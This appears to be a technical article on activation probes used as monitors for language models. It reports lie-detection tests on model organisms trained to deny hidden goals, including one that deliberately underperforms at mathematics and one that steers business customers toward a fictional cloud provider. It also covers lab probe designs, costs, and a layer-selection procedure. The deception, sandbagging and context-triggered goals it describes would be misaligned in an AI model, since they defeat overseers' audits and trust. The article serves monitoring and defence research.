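A text monitor can't distinguish an honest denial from a lie if the words are identical. FAR.AI tested this case with eight model organisms based on Qwen3.6-27B, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study of trained lies. Each had learned to deny its hidden goal. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, then removed its reasoning before running the probe.

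The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that had learned to underperform at mathematics. This last organism's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal until the context activates it.

Another model organism supports this explanation. It steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with free users. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false positive rate. The probe flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. A developer who audits a model in the wrong context could therefore miss a goal that the model pursues in another, whichever layers the probe reads.

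These results are much better than those of the earlier probes that Cooney and colleagues tested on trained lies, but they come only from lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged. Some other hidden goals may leave a weaker signal.

The final layer also did well here. As a baseline, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the log-probabilities of the two possible replies. This method reads only the final hidden state, as does Cooney and colleagues' method of asking unrelated questions. The median AUROC across the eight organisms was 0.913 for the baseline and 0.908 for the axial probe. For this kind of lie, the probe typically did no better than the model's own output scores, even though it read six earlier layers and had 7.6 million weights. On SHADE-Arena, however, the best probes clearly beat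 the same kind of baseline at a 1% false positive rate.

### What laboratories disclose

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both described probes for catching misuse, but they chose different depths. The costs in this table are not directly comparable.

| Monitor | Layers read | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini probes | One, from the middle | Over 10,000 times cheaper than a language-model monitor |
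| Anthropic's earlier linear probes | One, number not given | About 0.1% of the main model's computation (illustrative) |
| Anthropic's retrained last layer | The state entering the last layer | About 4.25% (illustrative) |
| Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* | All, in the published layer tests | About 1% for the whole system |

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The hardest problem was long inputs, because probes trained on short prompts did badly on them. In response, Google's researchers changed how the probe combines tokens but kept reading from one middle layer. Averaging over tokens can hide a harmful passage in a long document, so one of their designs uses the highest-scoring token instead.

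They also combined the probe with a language model. The system passes prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and leaves the rest to the language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided about 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers caution that none of this greatly reduces the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

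Anthropic's earlier work gives little reason to avoid the end of the network. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built detectors for prompts about biological weapons. In early experiments, the quality of linear probes "remained consistently high right up until the final layer", so they retrained a copy of just the last layer as a classifier, leaving the main model unchanged. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% of the main model's computation. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve performance.

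This result shows that the state entering the last layer still contains enough information to detect these prompts. It doesn't show that the original last layer passes the information on, because the retrained copy could process its input differently. But the early probing experiments suggest that little was lost in the original last layer either.

The newer Anthropic system uses a probe to screen every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier, a retrained Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that scores from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers, which helps explain why the combination works well. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the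 system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the computation.

### Computation, memory and delay

Reading every layer with a linear probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give an example with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, where the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The monitor also doesn't have to store all the layers' numbers as one long vector, because it can add each layer's part of the score to a running total.

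Attention across tokens and layers takes more compute. Meyoyan and Del Corro timed several designs on Llama-3.2-3B with prompts of up to 512 tokens. The model generated only one token per prompt, so the delay would be a smaller share of the total response time for a long reply.

| Setup | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With pooling over all layers | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
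| With learned token and layer weights | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With multi-head attention | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| With a separate 7-billion-parameter guard | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |

In FAR.AI's method, the monitored model must process an added question and both answers after every action. Anthropic's retrained last layer also needs an added instruction, which can delay the reply. A plain probe avoids this extra processing.

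A monitor that reads several layers can't finish until the model has computed the deepest one. A probe that reads layers at 30%, 60% and 90% depth has to wait for the 90% layer, so it loses most of the saving from early exit.

### A procedure for choosing layers

No published rule gives the right depth for a new model and task, so developers have to measure it. The following procedure guards against the main errors in the studies above.

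1. Sweep the whole network, including the last layer, with the same examples, tokens and type of probe at each depth. Leaving out the last layer assumes the answer to the question the sweep should settle. A small nonlinear probe is a useful check on a linear one.

2. Score the layers on data from sources that the training set doesn't include. Familiar data can favor a layer that reads the wording of the prompts, as when validation picked layers 4 and 5 of 80 for two lie detectors. If there are only a few sources, developers can hold out each one in turn and average the results.

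3. Repeat the training with different random seeds and samples, and treat layers as tied if their scores differ by less than the usual variation. Among tied layers, cost is a better reason to choose than a difference of 0.002 in AUROC.

4. Compare the best single layer with a small set of evenly spaced layers, keeping the tokens and training data the same. Then remove one layer at a time from the set. Without these comparisons, a developer can't tell whether an improvement comes from depth or from a larger probe. If several layers add nothing on shifted data, a single layer is simpler to maintain.

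5. Fix the layer or layer set before looking at the test data. Suppose 40 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measured score has an independent random error of about 0.01. The highest of the 40 will then be about 0.92 on average. Scores at neighbouring layers usually rise and fall together, which makes this bias smaller, but only fresh data can remove it.

6. Set the threshold on ordinary traffic, separate from the test data, at a false positive rate the service can afford. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 70% of them at a 1% false positive rate will raise about 10,000 false alarms and 70 correct ones per million exchanges. That may be acceptable for a first stage that passes cases to a stronger classifier, but not for one that blocks users. Estimating a very low rate also takes a lot of data, since 10,000 harmless exchanges should produce only about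 ten false alarms at a rate of 0.1%.

7. Test the monitor once on new data at that threshold, and repeat the procedure when the model changes. A probe can also lose its validity if developers train the model against it.
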